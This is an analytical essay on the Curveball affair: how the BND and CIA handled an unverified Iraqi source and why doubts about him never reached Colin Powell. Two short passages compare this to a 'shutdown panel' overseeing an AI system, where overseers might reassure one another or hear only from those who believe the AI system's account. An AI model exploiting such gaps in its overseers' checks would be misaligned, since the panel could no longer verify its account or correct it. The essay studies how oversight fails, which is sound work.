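The BND warned the Americans that nobody had verified Curveball's story, as the station's January cable confirms. On 3 February, Drumheller's division wrote that the BND "cannot vouch for the validity of the information" and that the Germans were concerned Curveball might not have had direct access to what he described. Fischer similarly wrote that German ministers told the BND to share everything it had, together with its assessment that the claims could be right or completely wrong.

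Hanning has defended the BND in similar terms. After he retired, he told the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that the United States had "misused the BND to start the Iraq War", The Local reported. Former senior BND officials told the paper that the service had repeatedly warned the CIA not to treat Curveball's information as fact, and Hanning had put his own concerns in the letter to Tenet. German authorities arrested Hanning in October 2026 on espionage allegations. ABC News' *Germany's former intelligence chief faces espionage allegations* (2026) reported that these involve documents he allegedly received from 2010 onward, so they concern another matter.

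Accounts of the letter differ in emphasis. In Deutsche Welle's *Curveball Affair* (2008), Max Stadler, a member of the German parliament who helped oversee the BND, said what he understood from press reports about it. The BND had reportedly written that it had not checked the information or confirmed it through a second source, and could not guarantee that it was reliable. Prados, who drew on Tenet's memoirs, mentions only the refusal of access and Curveball's unwillingness to go public. The letter could have contained all of this. In any case, the CIA's own messages show that the warning about verification reached the agency by another route.

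The BND also had some reason to think the Americans knew more than it did. A senior German official told the Los Angeles Times that American colleagues had repeatedly assured the BND that three or four sources supported Curveball. The supervisor of the case assumed the Americans also had plenty of material from satellites, spy planes and special forces. The Germans expected Powell to rely on other evidence as well, so a warning that the BND itself could not verify the story would have seemed sufficient.

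Other parts of the defence are less convincing. Hanning said the Americans had assured him that Powell would not use the German information in his speech, and that he complained to the CIA afterwards. He may have received that assurance, but the BND had agreed in December that the Americans could use the information publicly. On 3 February, two days before the speech, Drumheller's division still described that permission as in force.

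The warnings also seem to have been milder than the BND's private doubts. Calling a report unverified leaves open that it may be true, and the BND officially stood by Curveball's reporting even after the CIA had declared him a fabricator. *Case Study* recorded in March 2005 that the BND still held this position. According to Kundnani, the BND kept paying him until 2008.

Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, accused the BND of obstructing the CIA's attempts to question Curveball and said it therefore shared responsibility for the war. Stadler replied that he could not imagine one German report deciding the matter, since much American opinion had formed before Curveball's claims. That is a fair answer about the war, but it does not address the charge of obstruction. The Los Angeles Times reported that the BND had not checked Curveball's background before passing on his story,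 and that it then kept the Americans from questioning him. The BND's warning was accurate, but the agency withheld the interview that could have shown whether he was telling the truth.

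## How did analysts come to trust a man they could not question?

WINPAC's analysts had specific reasons for believing Curveball. On 19 December 2002 one of them argued about him with an officer from the Directorate of Operations, and the next day an assistant to the CIA's deputy director made the case for him in a memorandum, which the WMD Commission quoted in *Case Study*. The assistant wrote that American and allied agencies had judged Curveball credible, and gave five reasons: his reports were detailed and technical, the buildings he described existed, UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about mobile equipment, American contractors had confirmed his design, and a second Iraqi émigré had told a similar story. The assistant added that allied services had met in 2001 and judged his core reporting reliable.

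Most of these reasons for trusting him showed only that his story could be true. If a trained engineer had invented a weapons programme that Western governments already suspected, he would have passed nearly all the same checks.

### The technical detail and the contractors

When Curveball's first reports arrived in early 2000, WINPAC's analysts compared them with older intelligence and, as one of them later put it, found nothing "obviously wrong". Curveball described complicated equipment at length, and the experts thought he described it accurately. This showed that he knew something about the subject, but he could have learned the details at his old design office without ever seeing a germ truck.

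*Case Study* reports that in April 2002 a foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identified as MI6, told the CIA that it was also inclined to believe a significant part of what Curveball had said because of his technical descriptions. But it was not convinced that he was wholly reliable, and thought some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. WINPAC's analysts received this warning but did not change their minds.

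The newspaper reported that Curveball's inability or reluctance to supply many details also helped to convince analysts that he was honest. A BND analyst said Curveball would have been easier to suspect if he had claimed to be an expert on germ weapons. This reasoning has some merit, since liars often claim too much. But if analysts treat both what a source knows and what he doesn't know as reasons to trust him, little is left that could count against him.

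The assistant's note on the contractors ended with the words "it works". In *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, Leitenberg (2006), a specialist in biological weapons, concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only illustrations. Graphic artists at Battelle, an American research organisation, drew the trucks under a CIA contract, and nobody seems to have built a mock-up of the design or tested it.

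Leitenberg also thought that the artists had worked mainly from specifications that the CIA and its contractor drew up for the equipment such trucks would need. This conflicts with the Los Angeles Times' report that the artists started from Curveball's sketches. Leitenberg acknowledged that new information might prove him wrong. If he is right, the contractors never checked Curveball's design, because they were working from one the CIA had supplied.

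Another contractor started to build a mock-up truck in Maryland in September 2001. Leitenberg thought it was almost certainly for training special forces who might come across a real one, but he could not rule out that CIA officials had taken it as further support for the drawings. Even a working model would have shown only that engineers could build such a truck, not that Iraq had built one.

### Iraq's past and Iraq's buildings

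Curveball's story also fitted what analysts already suspected. Iraq had hidden a germ-weapon programme from inspectors until 1995, and Curveball said it began moving production onto trucks that year. A WINPAC analyst told the commission that the move was a logical step for a government trying to evade inspection.

The Iraqi documents were probably the best evidence on the assistant's list, because they had nothing to do with Curveball. The documents, which came to light in late 1995, were two undated handwritten notes on the letterhead of Iraq's military industry. They indicated that someone in the government had considered putting such equipment on vehicles, but not that anyone had done so. Iraqi officials denied ever having had mobile factories, though they admitted to much of the rest of the old programme.

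A story that fits expectations is weak evidence if the source could have known what his listeners expected. UN inspectors had searched for germ trucks openly. The Los Angeles Times reported that they raided parking lots and that in 1994, on a tip from Israeli intelligence, they stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream" and found ice cream inside. An Iraqi engineer could easily have heard about such searches and worked out what the inspectors hoped to find.

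The analysts also risked counting the same evidence twice. They believed Curveball partly because Iraq's record made mobile factories plausible, and then relied on his reports to conclude that Iraq had them. A germ-weapons analyst at the State Department later told Senate staff that American analysts had "a built-in bias" towards the idea of mobile factories because it matched their view of where germ-weapons programmes were heading worldwide.

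Satellite pictures showed buildings at the sites Curveball had named. A CIA analyst told Senate staff that this had looked like more corroboration at the time, although the pictures showed no sign of the mobile factories. In the December argument, Margaret Henoch, who led the CIA operations group that dealt with Germany, objected that the supporting evidence established only that Curveball had been to the place, not that he knew of any germ work there.

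Henoch also asked whether Curveball could have taken some of his information from public sources. According to the Los Angeles Times, WINPAC's chief analyst on the case said in one meeting that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet. "That's where he got it too," the operations group chief for Germany replied angrily.

Henoch had the better argument. A correct detail is evidence of secret access only if someone without that access would be unlikely to know it. In early February 2003 her division noted, citing WINPAC, that the information analysts could corroborate came from published literature or from pictures of places that may not have been restricted. So even the details WINPAC said it had confirmed included little that Curveball could have learned only from a secret programme.

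### The three other sources

The agencies also believed that three other human sources supported Curveball, but as far as the public record shows, none of the three described the trucks at Djerf al-Nadaf, where he said he had worked. If three people with separate knowledge had described the same programme, their agreement would have been much better evidence than anything else on the list.

One, the second émigré in the assistant's memorandum, was another Iraqi asylum seeker. In June 2001 he told Defense HUMINT that an armaments centre near Baghdad had germ-weapon facilities on trailers and that Iraqis were filling warheads there. In February 2003 the American doctor who had taken Curveball's blood wrote that nobody had evaluated this man's reliability and that his report contained inconsistencies. He asked why the report was being given credence now, when "we sure didn't give much credence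 to this report when it came out."

In October 2003 the asylum seeker took back what he had said about the mobile facilities. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why. According to *Case Study*, Defense HUMINT gave them no further information. By March 2005 it had neither recalled nor corrected the original report.

Another source, a former major in Iraqi intelligence, came to Defense HUMINT in February 2002 through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. He described research laboratories but did not mention production, so even if his report had been true, it would have only loosely supported Curveball's account of factories.

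The major's account was not true. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice warning other agencies about him. But the agency did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts who found the report had to remember the warning and realise that it applied. Analysts began using his claims again in July 2002, and the claims appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate that October and in Powell's speech the following February.

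The British avoided this error. In a January 2004 note quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, explained that MI6 had received the major's report but never issued it to British analysts.

Less is known about the remaining source, who reported that Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The commission left the details out of the public version of its findings. His report resembles one that MI6 received secondhand in September 2002, about mobile equipment supposedly used to make a protein supplement. That informant was suspicious of the equipment but did not connect it with germ weapons. If both agencies were relying on the same man, the Americans were treating him as a witness to something he had not claimed.

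The Los Angeles Times wrote that all three sources turned out to be frauds. The public evidence supports that claim about the major, and the asylum seeker's retraction makes his report worthless. All the commission said publicly about the remaining source was that he too had "proved problematic". The agencies had good reason to discount the major before they finished the estimate, and to be wary of the asylum seeker. Yet Powell told the Security Council, as Prados records, that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account.

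### The wall

Satellite pictures contradicted Curveball's account of the one site where he said he had worked. He had described trucks driving into a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, but the pictures showed a wall across their route. A WINPAC analyst told the commission that two foreign services had pointed this out in 2001. The Los Angeles Times reported that British intelligence gave such a warning, and that the pictures dated from 1997, the year he said he had helped assemble a truck there.

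The analysts disregarded the wall because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which they found plausible. They also speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive American satellites. The assistant's memorandum of December 2002 even cited the layout of Curveball's sites in his favour.

The analysts had some reason to suspect deception. Iraq had fooled American intelligence before the Gulf War and lied to inspectors for years afterwards, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. But a temporary wall would be missing from some pictures taken on other dates, so they could have checked those pictures to test the idea. The public record does not show whether they did. The question of the wall stayed open until March 2004, when a CIA officer asked Curveball to explain it and he could not.

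The analysts treated other negative evidence in the same way. When satellites could not find the mobile equipment that the other asylum seeker had described, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. The agencies wrote in the October 2002 estimate that they had identified the locations of Curveball's factories, but that Iraq had most likely moved the units since he defected. The CIA told a senior policymaker in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the factories were "well hidden".

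On this reasoning, pictures of the trucks would have confirmed the theory, and pictures of empty sites showed how well Iraq could hide them. The commission wrote in *Case Study* that analysts had made a similar argument about Iraq's aluminium tubes and built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". It objected that their suspicion that Iraq still had banned weapons hardened into a presumption, and that they came to require proof that Iraq did not have them. It did not blame them for starting from that suspicion.

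Before blaming the failed searches on Iraqi deception, the analysts needed to work out what they would expect to see if Curveball was lying, and how that would differ if Iraq was hiding the trucks. They seem never to have done this. The commission found no sign that they had considered the simplest explanation, which was that there were no trucks.

### From "could have" to "has"

The agencies' written judgements became firmer over three years, as these extracts from *Case Study* show.

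| Date | Who made the judgement | What they said about Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, before Curveball's reports | US agencies, in a worldwide estimate | It was "probably continuing work" on germ agents |
| December 2000 | US agencies, in a special report | "Credible reporting from a single source" suggested production, which they could not confirm |
| October 2001 | WINPAC | It "continues to produce" at least three agents |
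| September 2002 | George Tenet, the CIA's director, to Senate committees | "We know" it has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | US agencies, in the National Intelligence Estimate | It "has" biological weapons |

In December 2000 the agencies made clear that they had one source, that they thought his account plausible, and that they had not confirmed it. By October 2002 they had dropped all of these qualifications.

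The BND finished questioning Curveball in September 2001, so the analysts learned nothing new from him in the last year of that period. Bob Drogin told Harper's that the early American analysis was heavily qualified, and that officials saw the reports differently after the attacks of 11 September. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the caveats disappeared after the attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Those events gave officials good reason to worry more about germ weapons but provided no evidence about trucks in Iraq. The commission concluded that the analysts' assumptions, rather than political pressure, had misled them.

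The other human sources were the main new evidence. Reports from the asylum seeker and the major arrived after December 2000 and helped the agencies replace "a single source" with "multiple sources". The new wording was accurate, but it misled readers about the weight of the evidence. Curveball had supplied almost a hundred detailed reports on mobile facilities. The asylum seeker and the source who described the fermentation units had supplied one report each, and the major's report should not have been in the estimate.

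The CIA had given senior policymakers the same impression in July 2002, when it attributed its judgement about mobile facilities to "defectors". A State Department analyst later told Senate staff that, without Curveball, the agencies could honestly have said that Iraq had a motive for building mobile factories and was trying to obtain parts that would suit them.

The word "credible" caused a separate problem. In the estimate, the agencies called Curveball "an Iraqi defector deemed credible", apparently meaning only that his descriptions were technically plausible. An ordinary reader would think they had found the man himself trustworthy, and members of Congress had no reason to suspect a narrower meaning.

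The estimate opened with a flat statement that Baghdad "has" biological weapons, which went further than some of the analysts intended. The agencies did not repeat that statement in the chapter on biological weapons. A CIA germ-weapons analyst told Senate staff that, in retrospect, the sentence should have begun with "we assess". Readers would then have known that it was a judgement and not an established fact.

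### How the Germans and the Americans reassured each other

The BND's claim that the Americans kept citing three or four other sources is easy to believe, because the American agencies were telling their own government much the same thing. A German officer who doubted Curveball could reasonably have set those doubts aside after hearing that several other people had told the same story.

The Germans' view of Curveball reassured the Americans. At the 2001 meeting, representatives of the American, German and two other intelligence services judged his core reporting reliable. But neither the Americans nor the British had been able to question him, so they were mostly judging how consistent the German summaries were, and their agreement added little to what the Germans already thought.

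The assistant's December 2002 memorandum contained two signs that this support was weak. One allied service had recently repeated its favourable view but would not give details of the sources that might corroborate it. The service that had hosted the meeting seemed to be losing confidence in Curveball.

John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, took the BND's permission to use Curveball's claims in public as a sign that the Germans had confidence in them, though the BND had not promised that Curveball was telling the truth. Tenet wrote in his memoirs, which Prados quotes, that he never saw the letter from the BND's president and "had simply been told" that the service had cleared the material.

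The same thing happened inside the CIA. When a colleague passed on the American doctor's doubts about the sources, WINPAC's lead analyst replied that the centre had several sources on the programme and that the doctor had not seen all the reporting. The doctor could not easily dispute reports he had not seen, but he did know about the other asylum seeker and had a low opinion of him.

The assistant who wrote the December memorandum later gave the commission a lower count of the sources, saying that without Curveball the agencies had one other human source on germ weapons, "but not much more".

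By December 2002 WINPAC also had its own reputation at stake. It had already used Curveball's claims in its contribution to the estimate, as Prados points out, so rejecting his claims would have meant admitting that a judgement sent to Congress was unsound. The Americans recalled their reports in May 2004, and the British took even longer. Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that October that MI6 had formally withdrawn the liaison reporting on Iraqi germ production.

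A shutdown panel and its interviewers could reassure each other in the same way. The interviewers might accept an AI system's account assuming the panel will check it against the logs, while the panel accepts it because the interviewers didn't object.

### An illustrative example of counting sources

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much damage a wrong count can do.

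The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. It multiplies the starting odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the odds that Iraq has germ trucks start at 1 to 1, and a source is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they do not. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

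Four independent sources of the same quality give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that each learned of the trucks separately. Four intelligence services that have read the same summaries do not count as four sources.

If the wall is five times as likely to be there if the claim is false as if it is true, the odds that the claim is true must be divided by five. They fall from 3:1 to 0.6:1 with one source, and from 81:1 to about 16:1 with four.

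The middle row of the table shows a more careful count. It includes Curveball at 3 to 1 and two weaker sources at 1.5 to 1 each, and leaves out the known fabricator.

| What the analyst counts | Probability before the wall | Probability after the wall |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 75% | 38% |
| One source and two weak ones | 87% | 57% |
| Four independent sources | 99% | 94% |

An analyst who knows there is only one real source should now think the claim is more likely false than true or, on the more careful count, only slightly more likely true than false. But the wall will hardly change the mind of an analyst who believes there are four independent sources, and who may feel justified in looking for an excuse to ignore it.

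Explaining the wall as deception in effect gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, which leaves the probability based on one source at 75%. That ratio is correct only if the wall was equally likely to be there whether or not trucks used the building. This is hard to defend, because the wall would have blocked Iraq's way into its own factory if Curveball was telling the truth, but would have been an ordinary warehouse wall if he was lying.

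The CIA's remark about fruitless searches contained a plainer mistake, because a failed search can never make the trucks more likely to exist. Inspectors were certain to find nothing if the trucks did not exist, but might have found them if they did. Even if Iraq hid the trucks so well that a search had an 80% chance of missing them, one failed search would lower the odds that they existed from 3 to 1 (75%) to 2.4 to 1 (about 71%). Only someone who was already sure that the trucks existed could take the failed searches as evidence that they were well hidden.

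## Why did the doubts about him not reach Colin Powell?

Several CIA officers doubted Curveball before Powell described the mobile factories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and some had said so in writing, but Powell did not hear about their doubts. The WMD Commission concluded in *Case Study* that many people at the CIA had known of serious concerns about Curveball in the months before the speech, but it found no evidence that the agency's leaders had told Powell or any other policymaker.

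The commission could not establish exactly where the doubts stopped being passed on, because the officials remember the crucial conversations differently. Their e-mails and cables settle part of the dispute. Most of the warnings went either to WINPAC's analysts, who already believed Curveball, or to managers who thought the analysts should decide.

### The warnings before the estimate

The CIA's station chief in Berlin sent the "out of control" message of early 2001 to the Directorate of Operations, passing on a BND official's complaint. WINPAC's analysts saw it only because their main specialist on Iraqi germ weapons had close relations with the Counterproliferation Division, the part of the directorate that handled most messages about Curveball.

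The message was easy to discount because it described Curveball's behaviour, such as drinking and missing appointments, which did not show whether he was telling the truth about building germ trucks. The commission accepted that the early signs pointed more to instability than to lying, but thought they should have made the analysts more sceptical.

In April 2002, MI6 warned the analysts that Curveball sometimes behaved like a fabricator. This warning was harder to dismiss because MI6 also listed several inconsistencies in his reports. But MI6 said in the same message that it believed much of his story, and it continued to back his reports officially, so the analysts could find support in the message for the view they already held.

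### The lunch in Georgetown

The BND's representative in Washington was much blunter when he met Tyler Drumheller for lunch in the autumn of 2002. According to Drumheller, the representative said that he had attended interviews with Curveball, and that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be "a fabricator".

Drumheller told the commission that he passed this on up to the office of James Pavitt, who ran the Directorate of Operations, down to Margaret Henoch, whose group dealt with Germany, and across to WINPAC. At the time he thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence and he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

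Other people's memories partly support Drumheller. WINPAC analysts recalled hearing from his division that even the Germans did not think Curveball was a good source. David Kay, who later led the weapons search, also believed the BND had warned the CIA before the October estimate. Pavitt remembered learning that the Germans lacked confidence in Curveball, but thought he had probably heard it after the invasion.

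According to Tenet's memoirs, which Prados cites, the German representative denied part of this story when asked about it several years later. He said he had never called Curveball a fabricator and had only warned that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. We can learn little from this denial, because by Drumheller's account the German had said at the lunch that his service would deny its doubts if pressed. We would therefore expect a denial whichever man is telling the truth.

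John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, raised a better objection. He argued in April 2005 that if a foreign service had called its own source a possible fabricator, someone should have written a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. Nobody did, though the estimate was about to go to press. The commission cited only later interviews as evidence of what the German said. Even if Drumheller's memory is accurate, he handled a serious warning too informally.

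Politics also made the warning easier to doubt. Kundnani writes that Drumheller himself worried that the Germans might be playing down Curveball because Gerhard Schröder's government opposed the war. His colleagues could have suspected the same, though none is on record giving that as a reason for doubting the warning.

### The meeting of 19 December

The issue came up again in December, when the CIA was expecting a major speech about Iraq's weapons. One of McLaughlin's assistants called a meeting for 19 December to "resolve precisely how we judge Curveball's reporting on mobile BW [biological warfare] labs". The assistant told the commission that McLaughlin had realised how much the agencies' judgement on mobile factories depended on these reports. Henoch attended, along with a WINPAC analyst and an officer from the Counterproliferation Division.

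Henoch e-mailed her views beforehand to several operations officers, including Stephen Kappes, Pavitt's deputy. She began with "Although no one asked" in bold type. She wrote that Curveball probably "had some access to some of this information", that he had become less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement, and that he had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". She added that the Germans had developed some doubts and that the CIA knew very little about him.

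Henoch was more forceful in the meeting. By her own account, she repeated what the German had told Drumheller and said that nobody should rely on Curveball's information. She pointed out that his reporting had become much better over time, then declined after he received the German equivalent of a green card. The WINPAC analyst replied that his information was detailed and technically accurate, and questioned whether Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge them. Both women described the exchange as fairly heated.

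The assistant had to decide what to tell McLaughlin. He understood that Henoch thought Curveball's reporting did not "hold up", as he later told the commission. He also knew how important Curveball was, recalling him as "clearly the most significant source" on germ weapons. But he regarded the WINPAC analyst as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers.

The next day he drafted a memorandum summarising the meeting and sent it to the WINPAC analyst to proofread. The commission does not say whether he also sent it to Henoch. He wrote that the intelligence agencies had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review", and gave the analysts' reasons for believing him. He also acknowledged that "legitimate questions" remained about Curveball's veracity and were hard to resolve because the BND refused access to him. Further down, in a list of questions and answers, he noted that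 the Germans "may now be downgrading" their view of Curveball.

A careful reader of the whole memorandum would have learned that there was a problem, but not how serious Henoch thought it was. The passages the commission published do not mention the breakdown, the word "fabricator" or Henoch's advice not to rely on Curveball. They also attribute the remaining doubts to the lack of access, although Henoch had given several other reasons.

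The analyst responded by changing one word, "parked" to "housed", and asking why the Directorate of Operations had not shared the Germans' new evaluation with the analysts. If Henoch's account is right, she had told the analyst about the Germans' doubts in person the day before. The analyst may not have counted a spoken report of a private lunch as an evaluation.

The memorandum seems to have gone no further. The assistant said he would have used it to brief McLaughlin at their daily staff meeting. McLaughlin told the commission that he received no written summary and did not recall whether the meeting had taken place. He remembered only that the assistant had at some point mentioned some issues with Curveball in passing.

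Henoch also tried to reach the CIA's leaders through her own directorate. She told the commission that, within a day or so of the meeting, she and Drumheller took their concerns to Pavitt and Kappes. She said Pavitt told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that the analysts should do it. Pavitt did not recall this conversation but said he would have agreed that it was the analysts' decision. Kappes did not specifically recall it either, though he said that people at the CIA generally knew of the concerns. Drumheller did not remember it when the commission interviewed him a second time.

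Pavitt later spoke as if he had known about the quarrel all along. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (2005), he recalled "yelling and screaming about this guy" and said his officers had been calling Curveball "a stinker". He said he had not told Tenet because he did not learn how important Curveball was until after the invasion. He could have known about the quarrel without knowing that. But his apparent knowledge of the quarrel is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that he probably heard of the Germans' doubts only after the invasion, since those doubts were a large part of his officers' case.

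### The letter and the Berlin message

The 20 December letter to Tenet from August Hanning, the BND's president, could have told him directly about the German doubts, but Tenet has said he never saw it. In an interview reported in ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion*, Tenet said that the CIA's leaders did not find out about the letter until 2006, and that Hanning had written that he "could not independently verify" Curveball's story. This description supports the German politician Max Stadler's understanding that the letter contained a warning as well as a refusal of access.

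According to Prados, Tenet wrote in his memoirs that the cable containing the letter went to Drumheller, who never forwarded it, and that the Berlin station chief's requests for a reply went unanswered. If this is true, Drumheller, who most publicly accused his superiors of ignoring warnings, had failed to pass one on. No public document confirms Tenet's account of what happened to the cable, and he had an obvious interest in blaming Drumheller. But Drumheller's division certainly received the BND's answer to its own request, so it could have told Tenet what the letter said.

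The Berlin station answered the CIA's request for transcripts on 27 January 2003. It reported that nobody had verified Curveball's story and called him "problematical". The station deferred to headquarters, but advised that using an unverifiable source from a foreign service on such an important subject should take "the most serious consideration".

The CIA officers closest to the BND wrote this clear warning the day before Bush's State of the Union address. They were answering a request that, by Drumheller's account, was sent on behalf of Tenet's office, though Henoch had released it. The commission did not say whether anyone showed Tenet the reply. The station left the decision to headquarters, where the people most likely to read its message already agreed with it.

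### Powell's days at the CIA

Powell knew his reputation would suffer if the speech was wrong, and he took unusual care over it. From 29 January he and a State Department team, led by his chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, went through the intelligence item by item in a conference room beside Tenet's office. Tenet or McLaughlin took part and supplied the CIA officers, and specialists presented the evidence in their own fields. Powell and Tenet were still revising the text in New York late the night before he spoke.

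Powell told the Los Angeles Times that the mobile factories were a claim "we really pressed on" and that the CIA "stood by it adamantly". He said Tenet and his top deputies had personally assured him that the intelligence was "solid". He also said nobody told him about the argument over Curveball inside the agency.

Wilkerson remembers it the same way. He told the Washington Post in 2006, in an interview quoted by the blog Captain's Quarters, that no one had mentioned Drumheller or Curveball and he did not learn the codename until months later. Without a name, the State Department team could not easily have asked other officials what they thought of the man. Instead, they heard about an eyewitness who, as Wilkerson understood it, had been injured in an accident.

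The same review missed the former Iraqi major whom Defense HUMINT had already declared a fabricator. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the fabrication notice attended the sessions of 2 and 3 February but said nothing. He later explained that he had not realised the information under discussion came from the major. Powell, who was "not pleased", complained to the newspaper that people at his briefings had known about the notice.

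Powell repeatedly asked whether the evidence was good, which was most of what a careful decision-maker could do with the people in front of him. But Tenet and McLaughlin controlled which CIA officers attended, and the officers most worried about Curveball were elsewhere in the agency. A shutdown panel could question its interviewers just as persistently and still hear only from those who believed the AI system, unless it asked who disagreed and insisted on hearing from them.

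### What Drumheller says he told McLaughlin

The CIA also circulated drafts of the speech so that its offices could check the facts and protect their sources. Henoch received one and told the commission that she "couldn't believe" it relied on Curveball. She edited the language, though she could not recall exactly how, and told Drumheller about it. Drumheller says he struck out the passages based on Curveball and asked McLaughlin's assistant if he could speak to McLaughlin. Dawn's *WMD red flags ignored* (2006) reported that he gave the Washington Post a similar account, saying he had personally crossed out a reference to the laboratories.

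Drumheller said he saw McLaughlin that afternoon and told him that Curveball might be a fabricator. He recalled that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true," and seemed to be hearing of the problem for the first time. Drumheller said he also learned then that Curveball was the main support for the CIA's judgement on germ weapons.

McLaughlin told the commission that he did not remember such a meeting. He said Drumheller had never told him that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had raised reservations about it. His official calendar showed a meeting with Drumheller on 28 January, but McLaughlin said it concerned another subject, and a document from the time supports his account. The assistant did not remember Drumheller's call or a marked-up draft.

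Other people's memories support Drumheller's account. Henoch remembered him describing the exchange with McLaughlin shortly after it happened. Pavitt also remembered hearing about it from him, though the commission does not say when. Neither was present, so they can confirm only that Drumheller told the story. But if Henoch is right about the timing, Drumheller told it before anyone had a reason to argue over who had warned whom.

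The third is an operations officer who was checking whether the speech would endanger the CIA's sources. He recalled Drumheller expressing worry about the speech and saying that the Germans themselves considered Curveball a "flake". The officer summarised these concerns in an e-mail to another of McLaughlin's aides, for the aide to pass on to him. That aide remembered neither the e-mail nor any concerns about Curveball.

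The written exchange of 3 February certainly reached McLaughlin's office. In it, McLaughlin's assistant asked Drumheller's division to check Curveball's "current status/whereabouts" and wrote that the CIA wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises", such as press interviews with him or articles about his credibility. He also asked how people in Germany might react in the days after the speech. He mentioned the effort to check the intelligence, but his questions were about publicity, not whether Curveball had told the truth.

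Henoch wrote the division's reply, which Drumheller sent. The commission published five points from it. The first three covered Curveball's whereabouts, his lack of cooperation and the BND's permission to use his claims. The fourth was a warning that the Germans could not vouch for his information, and the fifth was about a magazine's report on German intelligence on Iraq. The assistant had a written warning two days before the speech, but it was in the middle of answers to other questions and was much weaker than what Drumheller says he had told McLaughlin in person.

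McLaughlin remembered following up with the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances that the reporting was credible. This suggests that he had heard of some problem. The conversation also fits his claim that nobody had given him the details, because he would probably have wanted more than the analyst's word if he had known what the German had said at lunch.

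Most likely, Drumheller did raise Curveball with McLaughlin, but less clearly than he later remembered, and McLaughlin considered the matter settled once he had spoken to the analyst. The commission reached a similar view. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts "in one way or another", but less sure that he had received the full information behind them.

McLaughlin's public defence, which Prados reproduces, was that "no one stepped forward" and that the doubters had passed up many chances to do so before and after the speech. This is partly unfair, because six days after the speech CIA operations officers wrote to another agency, Defense HUMINT, that nobody had vetted Curveball. But there is no sign that they also wrote to McLaughlin or Tenet. Drumheller claimed in his memoirs to have a two-foot pile of documents supporting his story. If it includes a message telling McLaughlin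 plainly that Curveball was probably a fabricator, it has never become public.

### The doctor's e-mail

The American doctor who had taken Curveball's blood in 2000 had been raising his concerns with CIA analysts for some time. On 4 February, the day before Powell's speech, he tried again. He later told Senate staff that when colleagues asked him to go over the draft, he decided that "I have got to go on record and make my concerns known."

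He wrote to the deputy chief of the Iraqi weapons task force in the CIA's Counterproliferation Division. According to the Los Angeles Times, he questioned the validity of Curveball's information and said the issues needed further inquiry before the CIA used it as the "backbone" of a major finding. He also described Curveball's hangover and asked how thoroughly the Germans had vetted him.

The deputy chief answered the same day, reminding the doctor that war was coming "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". He added that the "powers that be" probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew his subject. But he also said that, in the interest of truth, "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if the doctor honestly had reservations. There is no evidence that either man sent a warning.

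The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) contains the deputy chief's explanation. He told Senate staff that his remark about the war, which people often quote as proof that the CIA knew the evidence was false and did not care, was only his opinion that war looked inevitable. He said that managers would have listened to valid concerns, but that they had "heard it and heard it and heard it" from the doctor and did not want to hear it again. He called the doctor a "useful skeptic" and saw nothing new in the e-mail worth taking to WINPAC. He also believed that the CIA's germ-weapons analysts would not have gone ahead with the material unless they had already resolved the doctor's concerns.

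The deputy chief seems to have considered only whether the e-mail would be news to the analysts. WINPAC had already heard most of its contents, but Powell had heard none of them. The deputy chief told Senate staff that he wished he had acted, for "reasons of bureaucratic self-preservation", though he still thought the e-mail contained nothing WINPAC needed to know.

Tenet told the committee that any such concerns should have gone to Powell, but that the issue "did not come to the table". The committee concluded that the CIA should have alerted Powell to the problems with its sources on mobile factories.

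### The call from New York

Tenet and Drumheller agree that Tenet called Drumheller from New York that night to ask for a contact number for another foreign service. Drumheller says the call came at about midnight and that he reminded Tenet that the German reporting had problems. By his account, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says he called in the early evening and that they did not discuss Curveball.

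The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence* reported that Tenet issued a seven-page statement after the commission published its findings. He said it was his "strong recollection" that he and Drumheller had not spoken around midnight, and that if the information was true, it was "stunning and deeply disturbing" that nobody had brought it to him. Drumheller never accepted this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's obituary *Tyler S Drumheller CIA officer 63* (2015) quoted his reply that "everyone in the chain of command knew exactly what was happening."

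No other witness or document has settled what the two men said. But the call matters less than it might seem. Even in Drumheller's version, Tenet was tired, and the warning came at the end of a conversation about something else. Drumheller told him that some reporting had problems, but not that the speech relied on a man the Germans thought was probably lying. If Tenet had never heard of the dispute about Curveball, he could easily have missed the point.

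### Why the doubts grew weaker

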